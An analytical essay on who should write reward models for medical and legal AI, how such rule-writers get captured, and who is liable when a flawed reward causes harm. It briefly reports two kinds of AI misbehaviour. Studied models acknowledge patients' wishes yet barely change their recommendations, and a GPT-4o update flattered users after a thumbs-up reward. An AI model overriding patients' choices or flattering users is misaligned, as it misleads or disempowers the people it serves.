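Finished models behave much like this, although their training may not be the only reason. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) compared how 25 American physicians and 12 AI models answered 50 dilemmas with two options each. In 24 of the dilemmas, no more than 70 percent of the physicians chose the same option. When asked each question ten times, the typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times in 82 percent of the dilemmas. Its consistency was almost unrelated to how divided the physicians were.

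Chandak and colleagues also estimated how much weight each model gave to four values: autonomy, benefit to the patient, avoiding harm, and justice. They labelled which values each option served and looked at which options the model chose. Four models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, each gave autonomy 6 to 13 percent of the total weight, while the physicians as a group gave it 44 percent. These weights are rough, because six of the 12 models had a different top value when other physicians redid the labels. The finding that GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 were among the furthest from the physicians held up better.

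Rewarding a model for setting out both sides won't necessarily make it leave the choice to the patient. The models in this study usually discussed the values on both sides before making their consistent recommendations, and when the researchers stopped requiring them to choose, about 99 percent of responses still recommended one option. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) found something similar when patients stated their own preferences. Four models acknowledged those preferences every time, but their recommendations moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale from conservative to aggressive treatment. This was a small pilot with two patient cases, and the models rated the aggressiveness of their own recommendations.

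A criterion such as "acknowledges the patient's wishes" would give full marks to an answer that mentions those wishes and then ignores them. A better reward would use two versions of the same case, one with a patient who wants every possible treatment and one with a patient who wants to avoid side effects, and give credit only if the advice changes appropriately. Whoever writes the reward would still have to decide how far a patient's wishes should count, for example when a patient refuses a treatment that would save their life.

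### Rules that change with place and client

Professional standards also differ between countries. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each, which physicians in China wrote using a bank of 73 general criteria as a reference. Some of those criteria would make little sense elsewhere. Under them, the model should follow Chinese guidelines first, then East Asian ones, with European or American ones further down the list. It should not suggest drugs that China's regulator hasn't approved, and it should send patients to the appropriate tier of the country's hospital system. An answer recommending a new drug approved only in the United States could earn points under an American rubric but lose them on ClinConsensus.

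Local doctors did not meet the standard that local authors wrote. When physicians from leading Chinese hospitals answered 285 of the cases, their answers met an average of only 10 of the 30 criteria. The low scores may reflect how briefly doctors write more than how well they practise, but a reward built on these criteria would train a model to give answers quite unlike a Chinese doctor's usual reply.

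The project shows that a country can have its own judge model as well as its own criteria. Its team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba trained the small open model Qwen3-8B on physicians' verdicts. On answers from models not seen in training, the judge's agreement with two groups of physicians averaged 0.83, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.76 for GPT-5.1, which was stricter than the physicians. But writing the cases and criteria cost about 1.6 million yuan and involved 141 physicians. Mutisya and colleagues, who argued for local guidelines from Kenya, point to scarce data, inadequate infrastructure and young regulatory systems across Africa. The countries that a global rubric fits worst may therefore be the least able to pay for a replacement.

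When someone at a talk asked Kohane whether ethical codes would have to vary by ZIP code, he said yes, and that models can and should be tuned to reflect such differences, according to Harvard Medical School's *AI is Making Medical Decisions*. *The Human Values Project* (Kohane, 2025) calls for an international effort to record the decisions clinicians actually make and the ones they think they should make. The distinction matters because a reward that copied local practice would also copy local prejudice and shortages.

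Law varies even between US states. An injured person generally has one year to sue in Tennessee, two in California, three in New York and six in Maine. Lawyers' duties of confidentiality also differ, so a single national criterion would be wrong in at least one state. If a client plans a fraud that would seriously damage someone's finances, a New Jersey lawyer must report it to the authorities, while California's rules allow a lawyer to break confidence only to prevent a crime likely to cause death or serious injury.

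Judging a lawyer's work requires knowing who the client is. A clause that caps a supplier's liability at the price of the contract is good drafting by the supplier's lawyer but a serious failure by the customer's. Some duties apply whichever side a lawyer represents. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rules, for example, a lawyer who knows of a binding precedent against their own client must tell the court about it if the opponent doesn't. A bar association could write criteria for such duties once for everybody, but most criteria for drafting and negotiation would need to specify the client and the jurisdiction. When a user gives neither, the reward model should favour a response that asks for them.

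### One reward model or several

A single reward model for each profession would have advantages. Two patients with the same problem would be more likely to get the same advice, hospitals could compare products more easily, and when someone found a mistake in the criteria, the owner could correct it once for every vendor.

A shared reward model would spread its mistakes to every vendor. Suppose two models each give dangerous advice on one question in 20. If their errors are unrelated, a patient who asks both will get dangerous advice twice on about one question in 400. If both learned the error from the same reward model, that happens on one question in 20, and the second opinion makes the bad advice look more reliable. Today's models are not fully independent, since they learn from much of the same text. But in the study by Chandak and colleagues, the 12 models differed in their values about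 as much as the 25 physicians did, and a shared reward model would probably reduce those differences.

A patient whose hospital has bought only one model gains little from variety among models. Doctors can consult colleagues and patients can ask for another doctor, but Chandak and colleagues note that patient-facing models have no comparable safeguard. They suggest showing clinicians the advice of several models with different values. Someone would still have to choose the models and decide how to weigh their advice, so the question of whose judgement counts would remain, though on a smaller scale.

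Having several reward models also lets organisations choose the one that suits them. The evidence for this risk is indirect, but models already differ in ways organisations could exploit. In Basu's pilot, with no patient preference stated, GPT-5.2 rated its advice at 3.5 on the aggressiveness scale, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro rated theirs at 2.0. An insurer that wanted fewer procedures could buy a conservative model without writing any criteria itself.

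The University of Minnesota Consortium's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* reports that Kohane led a proposal, published by Goldberg and colleagues, to label each tool with the values behind its recommendations. Developers would disclose any deliberate tuning, and testers would report how the model's answers to a library of dilemmas compare with those of patients, clinicians and insurers. A label would help a patient see that a hospital's model leans toward scans. It would also help an insurer find a model that recommends fewer scans, so labels would work best alongside limits on what anyone may sell.

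Those limits could be a shared minimum that every vendor would have to train on, covering drug doses, urgent care for very young babies and honesty toward courts. Professionals agree most readily about clearly good and clearly bad answers, so the minimum would rely on the judgements they make most consistently. Beyond that minimum, several reward models could be allowed, so that countries, patients and clients could differ. The hard part would be deciding which disagreements to allow, because a company that profits from a lenient answer will argue that it reflects a reasonable difference of opinion.

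## Capture: how each kind of author has been bent

Whoever decides which disagreements a reward may allow will come under pressure from people who stand to profit from the decision. Capture occurs when this pressure bends a rule-maker's decisions toward the interest of a company, a profession or a political faction. No captured reward model has come to light, but vendors, professional bodies, regulators and consortia, or organisations much like them, have all faced such pressure over older kinds of rules.

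### Companies that wrote their own criteria

Practice Fusion ran a medical-records system that showed doctors alerts with advice about the patient on the screen. According to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay Largest Criminal Fine in Vermont History*, drug companies paid to sponsor some alerts. In exchange, they could help choose the guidelines behind an alert, set the criteria for when it appeared and sometimes draft its wording. An opioid maker's marketing department paid nearly $1 million for an alert about pain. Practice Fusion had promised that the alert would earn the company a good return by leading doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids.

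The doctors had no reason to think that the advice was advertising. Federal investigators uncovered the deal and also found that the company had misrepresented what its software could do. In January 2020 Practice Fusion admitted taking kickbacks from the opioid maker and agreed to pay $145 million. The payment also settled allegations about thirteen other sponsored alerts, which the company did not admit. It had to publish documents about the scheme and let an independent organisation approve any future sponsored alert.

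The sponsors paid to choose the guidelines, which is much like choosing a reward model's reference answers, and to set the criteria and wording, which is much like writing its rubric.

United Behavioral Health, a large American insurer, wrote its own criteria for deciding when to pay for mental health and addiction treatment, and stricter criteria saved it money. Patients whose claims it had refused sued in *Wit v. United Behavioral Health*, and in 2019 the trial judge found that the criteria fell short of the profession's accepted standards. The criteria covered acute crises but not long-term conditions, according to a description of the ruling by The Kennedy Forum, a mental health advocacy group. Proskauer's *Ninth Circuit Defers to Plan Design and Administrative Discretion* adds that the judge found cost-benefit analysis in the criteria and no separate criteria for children. The judge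 also found that United had declined to adopt a medical society's addiction criteria because the insurer's finance department would not approve the change.

The judge ordered the insurer to reconsider about 67,000 claims, but the patients lost much of this on appeal. *9th Circ.'s Latest UBH Ruling Ignores Case's Core Issue* (DeBofsky, 2023) reports that the appeals court issued three opinions, and that the last, in August 2023, replaced the one from January. The final opinion reversed the judgment on denied benefits and part of the judgment on the insurer's duty to its members, and sent other questions back to the trial court. The court reversed mainly because the insurance plans excluded treatment below accepted standards but did not promise to cover all treatment that met them. A company can therefore let cost shape its criteria and still keep them if its contracts leave it enough discretion.

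California had already passed a law in 2020 that requires insurers to judge mental health and addiction claims by the latest criteria from the non-profit professional association for the relevant specialty. Insurers still apply the criteria but no longer write them, and many people propose the same division of work for rewards. The law does not cover employers that pay for their staff's care themselves, because federal law governs those plans. The California law also replaces one financial interest with another, since the associations' members earn money from treatment.

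Credit rating agencies graded their own customers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that created mortgage securities chose which agency would rate them and paid the fee, so a strict agency could lose the work. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006, according to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Griffin and Tang (2012) studied 916 bundles of debt and found that a leading agency often adjusted its own model's results upward. The bundles with the largest adjustments later had the worst downgrades.

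Defaults showed that the ratings were unreliable, and congressional investigators then obtained the agencies' internal emails. Standard & Poor's paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle government lawsuits, and Moody's paid $864 million in 2017. Issuers still pay for most ratings. A vendor selling a medical model to insurers would also depend on customers with a stake in the scores, and publishing the model's formula would not help much if the vendor could quietly adjust the scores afterwards.

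### Professions with something to sell

Drug and device companies pay many of the doctors who write guidelines. Mitchell and colleagues (2016) looked up 125 authors of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network's guidelines in a federal database of industry payments and found that 86 percent had received at least one. The authors averaged about $10,000 a year in fees, meals and travel, and far more in research funding.

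These payments don't prove that the guidelines are biased, because companies and guideline panels both want to work with leading cancer specialists. Nejstgaard and colleagues (2020) pooled studies that compared guidelines with and without conflicts of interest. Guidelines whose authors had conflicts were 1.26 times as likely to favour the product, but the uncertainty range was 0.93 to 1.69, which includes no effect.

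The Infectious Diseases Society of America faced an accusation of capture over its 2006 Lyme disease guideline, which found no convincing evidence for treating lingering symptoms with months of antibiotics. Patients' groups and doctors who offered that treatment objected, and Connecticut's attorney general opened an antitrust inquiry. He alleged that some panel members had undisclosed ties to insurers and test makers, and that the society had excluded doctors with other views. The society denied this and pointed out that its authors gained nothing by recommending short courses of cheap generic drugs.

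Under a 2008 settlement, an outside ethicist screened a new panel for conflicts of interest. The panel reviewed all 69 recommendations and in 2010 upheld every one. The original process may have been flawed, but the new panel found no sign that it had distorted the medical advice. The case is at least as good an example of outsiders using an elected official to pressure a professional body.

A profession can also protect its income without payment from industry. Dentists held most of the seats on North Carolina's dental board, which ordered teeth-whitening businesses to stop offering a service that dentists sold at higher prices. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the board was not immune from antitrust law, because the state had not actively supervised it.

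Doctors now have a similar stake in AI. In September 2026 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told a summit that AI could give a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country" (Littrell, 2026, *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*). An OpenAI executive said at the same event that failing to get an AI second opinion was already malpractice. The next day, the AMA and five specialty societies said that such claims diminish physicians' expertise and could undermine patients' trust. They argued that physicians see patients in context, ask questions and take responsibility for the care they give.

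The point about responsibility is good, because a chatbot has no licence to lose. But the six groups represent people who are paid for work that AI might take over, and the AMA also earns royalties from medical billing codes. Their opponents are no more neutral. OpenAI and Anthropic helped sponsor the summit, and Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist whose firm has invested in OpenAI, co-wrote a *JAMA* paper that favoured AI-only care for cognitive medical tasks.

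This kind of self-interest would be hard to recognise in a reward. A medical society that gave generous points for "advises seeing a doctor" could sincerely describe the criterion as caution. A feverish newborn does need a doctor, but rewarding the same advice for every adult with a cold would also create many paid appointments for doctors.

### A government that replaced its advisers

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines. Federal law requires most insurers to cover the vaccines the committee recommends. On 9 June 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members.

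Kennedy (2025), in *RFK Jr.: HHS Moves to Restore Public Trust in Vaccines*, gave conflicts of interest as the reason for removing the vaccine advisory committee's members. BioWorld's *US HHS guts vaccine advisory committee* reports that the health department also objected to the Biden administration's appointment of 13 of the members in 2024, which would have kept the next administration from choosing a majority until 2028. In the government's view, the removals undid its predecessor's capture of the committee.

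Critics saw the dismissals themselves as capture. The head of the American Public Health Association called them a "coup", according to epocrates' *RFK Jr. abruptly dismisses all members of CDC vaccine panel*. Manatt's *Secretary Kennedy Fires, Quickly Renames CDC Vaccine Advisory Committee Members* notes that the committee already met in public, vetted its members for conflicts and published those conflicts online.

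Kennedy named the first replacements two days later. Over the next six months, the new committee voted against flu vaccines containing the preservative thimerosal and stopped recommending routine COVID-19 vaccination. It also voted 8–3 to make hepatitis B vaccination an individual decision for newborns whose mothers test negative. In January 2026 the health department cut the number of routine childhood vaccinations from 17 to 11 without consulting the committee.

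The American Academy of Pediatrics, which used to agree on a single vaccine schedule with the CDC, published a rival one covering 18 diseases. Twelve medical and health organisations endorsed it, according to epocrates' *AAP releases 2026 pediatric immunization schedule, diverging from CDC guidance* (2026). Kennedy had called an earlier version "corporate-friendly" and warned doctors that recommendations outside the CDC's list carried no federal protection from liability.

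The academy and other medical groups also sued. A federal law requires advisory committees to be "fairly balanced", and Murphy (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, found that the new committee probably was not. By the judge's count, only six of its 15 members had any meaningful experience with vaccines. Choosing members had traditionally taken about two years, but Kennedy's department took less than four months. These findings weaken the government's explanation, because it could have replaced experts who had conflicts of interest with experts who had none.

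The judge suspended 13 appointments, the three votes and the January schedule. The government appealed only over the appointments. Woodward and Zorn (2026) argue for the government in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* that courts should not vet advisers, whose recommendations bind nobody until the CDC's director adopts them. They also say the order went too far because it left the committee with too few members to add new vaccines to the schedule.

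At a hearing on 6 October 2026, some appeal judges had doubts about the order too. The chief judge said it did not explain why the law allowed the court to block the appointees (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*). By then the committee had cancelled two meetings. The lawsuit had restored the old schedule, but nobody could update it.

Suppose a federal agency had owned the reward model for questions about childhood vaccines and used the CDC's schedule as its reference answers. Vendors would have had to train their models toward the shorter schedule in January 2026 and back again in March. In the meantime, a parent asking a chatbot about hepatitis B might not have learned that most paediatricians disagreed with its answer. The academy was free to publish a rival schedule, as anyone is, but it could not have retrained the vendors' models.

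### Consortia and the people who interpret their rules

The best-known case of capture at a standards body involved no change to the standard. In the early 1970s McDonnell & Miller dominated the American market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when its water runs low. A small competitor, Hydrolevel, began selling one with a time delay. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published the boiler safety code, which most states had adopted into law, and a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the part covering these devices.

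He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman and drafted a letter asking ASME whether the code permitted a time delay. The chairman wrote the reply, which implied that a device with a delay would be unsafe, and ASME sent it on its letterhead. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then showed it to customers. Hydrolevel learned about the letter from a former customer. A newspaper article and a Senate hearing later revealed who was behind it. In *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982) the Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law, although the society had not known what its volunteers were doing. The court reasoned that liability would push ASME to supervise its volunteers.

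A consortium's rubric would have the same weak point, because whoever chose the judge model would control how it was interpreted.

The National Quality Forum endorsed quality measures for American hospitals. The US government alleged that while Charles Denham co-chaired the Forum's committee on safe practices, his companies received more than $11 million in undisclosed payments from CareFusion, which made a skin cleanser for use before surgery. A former CareFusion executive exposed the payments in a whistleblower lawsuit. CareFusion settled for $40.1 million in 2014, and Denham, who denied wrongdoing, settled for $1 million in 2015. The Forum cut its ties with him and tightened its conflict-of-interest rules. It is less clear how much the payments changed the committee's recommendations.

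In 2025 senior officials at the US health department accused the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) of acting like a cartel, in which large hospital systems and technology companies could set rules that start-ups would struggle to meet. CHAI replied that many of its members are start-ups and that its guidance is voluntary. The critics have not identified any payment, or any rule that the large members bent, so for now their complaint is a reasonable worry about who can afford to take part.

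### Why a slanted reward is harder to notice

In most of these cases, the people who objected had something they could examine. A reward model would often give them much less.

| Case | What outsiders could examine | Counterpart in a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| *Wit* | The insurer's written criteria | The training rubric, which vendors rarely publish |
| Hydrolevel | A letter that customers had seen | The judge model's verdicts, stored on the vendor's computers |
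| Credit ratings | Defaults on the bonds | Harm to patients or clients, which may take years to appear |
| Vaccine committee | Public dismissals, votes and a new schedule | A change in the weights, which nobody has to announce |

A slant in the reward can also be small enough that every answer looks reasonable. Suppose two drugs suit a patient equally well, and a model recommends each half the time. A sponsor then gets answers that recommend its drug one extra point out of 20, or 0.05. Under the formula that turned a narrow majority of labellers into near-uniform advice, with the same penalty strength of 0.05, this multiplies the odds of recommending the sponsor's drug by e, or about 2.7, so the model now recommends it 73 percent of the time.

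No doctor reading one of those answers would find a mistake in it. A tester who asked the same question a hundred times would probably notice the pattern, but might miss a smaller slant. With a lead of 0.01, the sponsor's drug gets 55 percent of the recommendations, and the tester would need about 800 answers to distinguish this reliably from an even split. For most real pairs of drugs, the tester also wouldn't know what the split ought to be.

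Even a tester who found the slant might not know where it came from. The model could have picked it up from the text it first learned from, from the judge model, or from the base model, whose preferences Christian and colleagues showed can survive a lot of further training. A vendor accused of favouring a sponsor could plausibly blame any of these, but Practice Fusion couldn't, because somebody had to write each alert.

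On the other hand, investigators can show a model the same patient 800 times, which they can't do with a doctor. Anyone with access to the reward model can also test it more directly by replacing the sponsor's drug with its competitor in a finished answer and seeing whether the score changes. This would catch a favoured product quickly, but it would be less useful for detecting a general lean toward more treatment or referrals, where there is no obvious word to swap.

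### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Disclosure is the most common safeguard, and it can backfire. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had volunteers estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimate was high. When these advisers had to disclose their incentive, they exaggerated more than when they could hide it, and the volunteers did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Disclosure is more useful to investigators. Mitchell and colleagues could measure payments to cancer specialists only because a federal law required companies to report them.

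It is easier to enforce a balance rule than to tell whether it improves a committee's recommendations. The medical groups in the vaccine lawsuit relied on such a rule and would have had a weaker case against the appointments without it. But there is little direct evidence that balanced committees write better recommendations. The Lyme review is one of the few cases in which a second panel, screened for conflicts, redid the first panel's work, and the second panel reached the same conclusions. Balance rules also don't prevent a side letter like the one at ASME, which two or three people can arrange between meetings.

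The strongest evidence of capture comes from changes in who pays. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's charged investors for corporate bond ratings until 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds and found that Standard & Poor's was stricter until it also started charging issuers, after which the difference disappeared.

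Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran a randomised trial of the same idea in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent a second team to recheck some of the readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement was due to the change in payment alone.

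The same design could work for a reward. Vendors would pay a levy into a pool, the pool's administrator would assign a laboratory to check each vendor's rubric and judge model, and a second laboratory would repeat a sample of the checks. This would especially suit the licensed verifiers that Hadfield and Clark proposed, because vendors could no longer choose a lenient one.

Kennedy's power over the vaccine committee came from appointing and dismissing its members, so levy funding would not have protected it. Fixed, staggered terms with dismissal only for misconduct would have made it harder to replace everyone in a day. They would also have strengthened the government's complaint, because the previous government's appointees would have controlled the committee for years after voters had chosen a new one.

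Antitrust law gives a competitor like Hydrolevel a reason to investigate, because a successful plaintiff can collect three times its losses. But the lawsuit comes after the damage, and an official can use the same law to pressure a body whose conclusions are sound, as the Lyme case suggests. Antitrust law also applies mainly to agreements between competitors and to dominant companies that exclude rivals. A consortium's shared rubric would clearly be open to challenge, but an ordinary vendor that tilted its own reward toward a paying customer would face much less antitrust risk. Anti-kickback law would help mainly where a federal health programme paid for the product.

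## Who answers for harm when the reward was wrong

Antitrust and anti-kickback laws deal with deliberate misconduct. If a reward harms someone because its author overlooked something, the injured person has to rely on ordinary negligence and product liability law.

Suppose a medical society writes a rubric for questions about urinary infections and licenses it to a vendor. The rubric gives points for choosing a suitable antibiotic, getting the dose right and considering the patient's kidney function, but not for checking what other drugs the patient takes. The vendor trains a model on the rubric and sells it to a hospital. A doctor there asks about a 74-year-old woman who takes the blood thinner warfarin. The model recommends the common antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole without mentioning that it strengthens warfarin's effect. The doctor prescribes it, and a week later the woman has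 a serious stomach bleed.

The AMA's *For health AI to work, physicians and patients have to trust it* describes almost the same case and asks whether the physician, the algorithm's owner or the people who trained it should be responsible. In the United States, the woman could sue the doctor, the hospital, the vendor and the society. To win a negligence claim, she would have to prove that each defendant owed her a duty of care and caused her injury by breaching it.

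### The doctor and the hospital

The doctor clearly owed her a duty. She would need an expert witness to show that the prescription fell below the standard of care, the level of skill the law expects of a professional. Courts traditionally judged this by what doctors customarily do. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, approved a restatement of malpractice law that instead bases the standard on what similar practitioners regard as competent. Under this test, a jury could find a common practice inadequate, and could treat published guidelines as evidence without being bound by them. The restatement has legal force only where courts adopt it, though they often follow the institute's work.

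This doctor would probably lose under either test, because standard references list the interaction and pharmacy software flags it. That could change if doctors come to rely on AI models for such checks. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) notes that the standard of care may evolve to include AI. An expert could then testify that a competent doctor would have trusted the model too. Doctors also worry about being held liable for not using AI, and the AMA has asked states to address that liability as well as liability for using it.

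If the hospital employs the doctor, it will usually have to pay for the doctor's negligence. The hospital could also be negligent itself, for example if it bought the model without testing it or ignored earlier complaints. Its contract may also require it to cover the vendor's losses. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the American Medical Association's October 2026 liability framework targets such indemnification clauses.

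The framework gives physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI separate responsibilities. The AMA thinks physicians shouldn't have to protect patients from harm by tools whose development and deployment they largely don't control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). In November it went further and called for laws to protect physicians who use an AI product as intended, to make AI companies carry adequate liability insurance, and to hold hospitals and other organisations responsible for errors by products they require people to use (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*).

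The argument is strongest when the doctor can't check what went wrong, as in one of the AMA's examples, a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results. The argument is weaker here, because the doctor could have looked up the interaction in a minute. The doctor's protection would also depend on what "as intended" means. If the vendor's instructions tell doctors to verify every prescription, a doctor who didn't verify this one might lose the protection, and vendors would have a strong incentive to write their instructions that way.

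### The vendor

Vendors already use their contracts to avoid liability. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama in which the developer of a tool that screened for heart abnormalities escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Drug and device makers have a similar defence in most states, because warning the doctor usually satisfies their duty to warn the patient. That defence would help this vendor less, since its model gave the doctor no warning.

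The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products even if they took care, and they can't use contract clauses to limit that liability. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. A clinical model that recommends a dangerous combination without comment would probably fail that test. A general notice telling doctors to check its answers wouldn't change that because, according to the directive's recitals, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

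The woman would still have to prove the defect and its link to the bleed, but the directive makes this easier. Once her claim looked plausible, a court could order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, which might include its training rubric and test results. If the vendor refused, the court would have to presume that the model was defective. If technical complexity made her case excessively difficult to prove, she would need to show only that a defect, or its role in her injury, was likely. The vendor could try to rebut these presumptions, but it couldn't pay her less because the doctor was also at fault.

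American law is less settled, partly because courts have often treated software as a service rather than a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed over the app's design, but not over the ideas its characters expressed. The judge also declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would define AI systems as products nationwide and let people sue developers over defective designs.

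### Whether a reward can be a design defect

Many states consider a design defective if a reasonable alternative would have avoided a foreseeable harm. Strictly speaking, the defect here would be in the trained model, because the hospital never receives the reward model. But the reward shapes the trained model, much as a mould shapes a plastic part. A rubric with no criterion on interactions would therefore be good evidence of how the defect arose, and the same rubric with the criterion added would be an obvious alternative design.

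Vendors themselves sometimes trace a model's bad behaviour to a reward. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users, and said that a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

The woman's lawyers would ideally have an expert retrain the model with the missing criterion and count how often each version fails to warn. If the better reward never causes the model to miss an interaction it would otherwise have caught, the chance that it would have produced a warning in her case is

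(old failure rate − new failure rate) ÷ old failure rate

Suppose the original model fails to warn in 70 percent of warfarin cases. If the retrained one fails in 5 percent, the chance that the rubric's gap caused the failure is 65/70, or 93 percent, well above the "more likely than not" standard that civil courts usually require. If the retrained model still fails in 40 percent, the chance is 30/70, or 43 percent, and she could lose even though the gap was indefensible. The second result is quite possible, because a lenient judge model might give credit for a vague remark about "other medications". She would also have to show that the doctor would have heeded the warning.

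This experiment requires the original training setup, which normally only the vendor has. American courts can order a defendant to hand over such material, usually on condition that the other side keeps it confidential. But an expert's time and the computing power would be expensive, and a patient with a modest injury might not find a lawyer willing to pay for them.

### The society that wrote the rubric

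The woman never dealt with the medical society, and American courts disagree about whether an organization that writes a standard owes a legal duty to people like her. The closest precedent also concerns an omission.

William Snyder caught HIV from a transfusion during heart surgery in New Jersey in August 1984. No direct test for the virus was in use yet, but in January 1983 a task force at the Centers for Disease Control had recommended questioning donors about their risk and using surrogate tests, which look for another sign common among infected people. One candidate was an existing test for hepatitis B antibodies. The American Association of Blood Banks (AABB), which set standards for most of the country's blood banks, didn't recommend surrogate testing, arguing that it was unnecessary, expensive and likely to waste good blood.

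In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), the New Jersey Supreme Court voted six to one to uphold a jury verdict that made the association liable for 30 percent of $1.35 million in damages, or $405,000. The majority emphasised the association's dominance. It inspected and accredited its members, the state accepted those inspections in place of its own, and the director of the local blood centre called the association's standards "basically the Bible of the blood center". The centre's director and medical director testified that they would have used a test if the association had recommended one.

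In *N.N.V. v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1999), a California appeal court heard a similar claim about the same association's conduct over the same period and found that it owed no duty. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2000), the court weighed factors such as how closely the association's conduct was connected with the injury, and foreseeability was the plaintiff's biggest obstacle. The court added that even if the association had owed a duty, it hadn't breached it.

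Courts have also split over whether the National Spa and Pool Institute, a trade association that published minimum dimensions for pools with diving boards, owed a duty to people who used those pools. The Alabama Supreme Court held in *King v. National Spa and Pool Institute* (1990) that it did. In *Meneely v. S.R. Smith* (2000), a Washington appeal court upheld a verdict against the institute for a teenager paralysed by a dive into a pool built to its standard. The institute had learned from research that some dives into such pools were dangerous, but had neither changed the standard nor warned anyone. Its share of the damages was about $6.6 million, and it sought bankruptcy protection. But in *Meyers v. Donnatacci* (1987), a New Jersey trial court found no duty, because the standards were voluntary and the institute didn't control the companies that used them.

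A society that writes rewards could weaken its legal defense by keeping control over how they are used. The patient's lawyer could cite the society's right to reject judge models, keep the held-out test or withhold its name as evidence that it resembled the blood bank association more than a publisher of optional advice. A contract requiring the vendor to train on every criterion would also help the patient prove causation, because the vendor would have had to use the missing criterion if the society had written it.

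A society that only publishes a rubric for anyone to use faces less legal risk. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide lost their case against its publisher because the court held that the ideas in a book aren't a product. The EU directive also excludes information, so it probably wouldn't cover a written rubric. A trained reward model is software, but it may not count as a component, since the vendor doesn't integrate it into the finished product. The society could still be sued for negligence under national law.

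### Regulators and official approval

If an agency had written the faulty rubric, the woman would probably recover nothing from the agency. People can sue the US government for negligence under the Federal Tort Claims Act, but not over decisions that involve policy judgement, such as which dangers a rubric should cover. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has a broader immunity from damages, with exceptions for bad faith and breaches of human rights.

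The American immunity doesn't cover an official who ignores a specific instruction. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the family of a baby who caught polio from a vaccine alleged that the government had licensed it without receiving test data that the rules required. The Supreme Court let that claim proceed. If the law required the FDA to see interaction tests before approving a clinical model and an official approved it without them, the woman might have a case against the government.

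Official approval can also protect the company from lawsuits. During Charles Riegel's heart procedure in 1996, a Medtronic balloon catheter burst after the doctor inflated it beyond its rated pressure. The FDA had approved the catheter through its most demanding review, premarket approval. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that federal law barred state-law claims that such a device should have been safer than the FDA required. Patients can still sue if the company broke the FDA's requirements.

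For now, few AI products are protected from state lawsuits by FDA review. The FDA clears most AI devices because they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and the Supreme Court held in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that this easier route generally doesn't block state claims. But if the FDA began approving a model's reward through a full review, someone harmed because the reward omitted a criterion might find that neither the agency nor the vendor had to pay. Congress could prevent this by stating that approval sets a minimum standard and doesn't displace state law.

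The EU directive has a narrower exemption, for defects that exist because the product complied with legal requirements. A vendor that trained on a mandatory rubric couldn't easily use this exemption to excuse a missing warning unless the rules prevented the vendor from adding one. A voluntary standard wouldn't count as a legal requirement, even if following it gave the vendor a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

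### Bad advice about law and money

People who lose money through bad legal or financial advice have fewer options, because the EU directive doesn't cover purely economic loss and product liability in the United States generally doesn't either. Suppose a chatbot tells an injured person in Tennessee that they have two years to sue, when they have one. If they used the chatbot alone, they have no lawyer to sue. If their lawyer relied on it, they could sue the lawyer, but they would have to prove that the original case would have succeeded.

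Some plaintiffs and legislators therefore treat chatbot advice as unlicensed practice. In March 2026 Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in Chicago, alleging that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence by helping a woman reopen a disability case she had already settled. Nippon was the woman's opponent in that case and wanted its legal costs back. A New York bill, S7263, would let people sue a chatbot's owner over substantive advice that only a licensed professional may give, even if the owner had notified users that they were talking to a machine.

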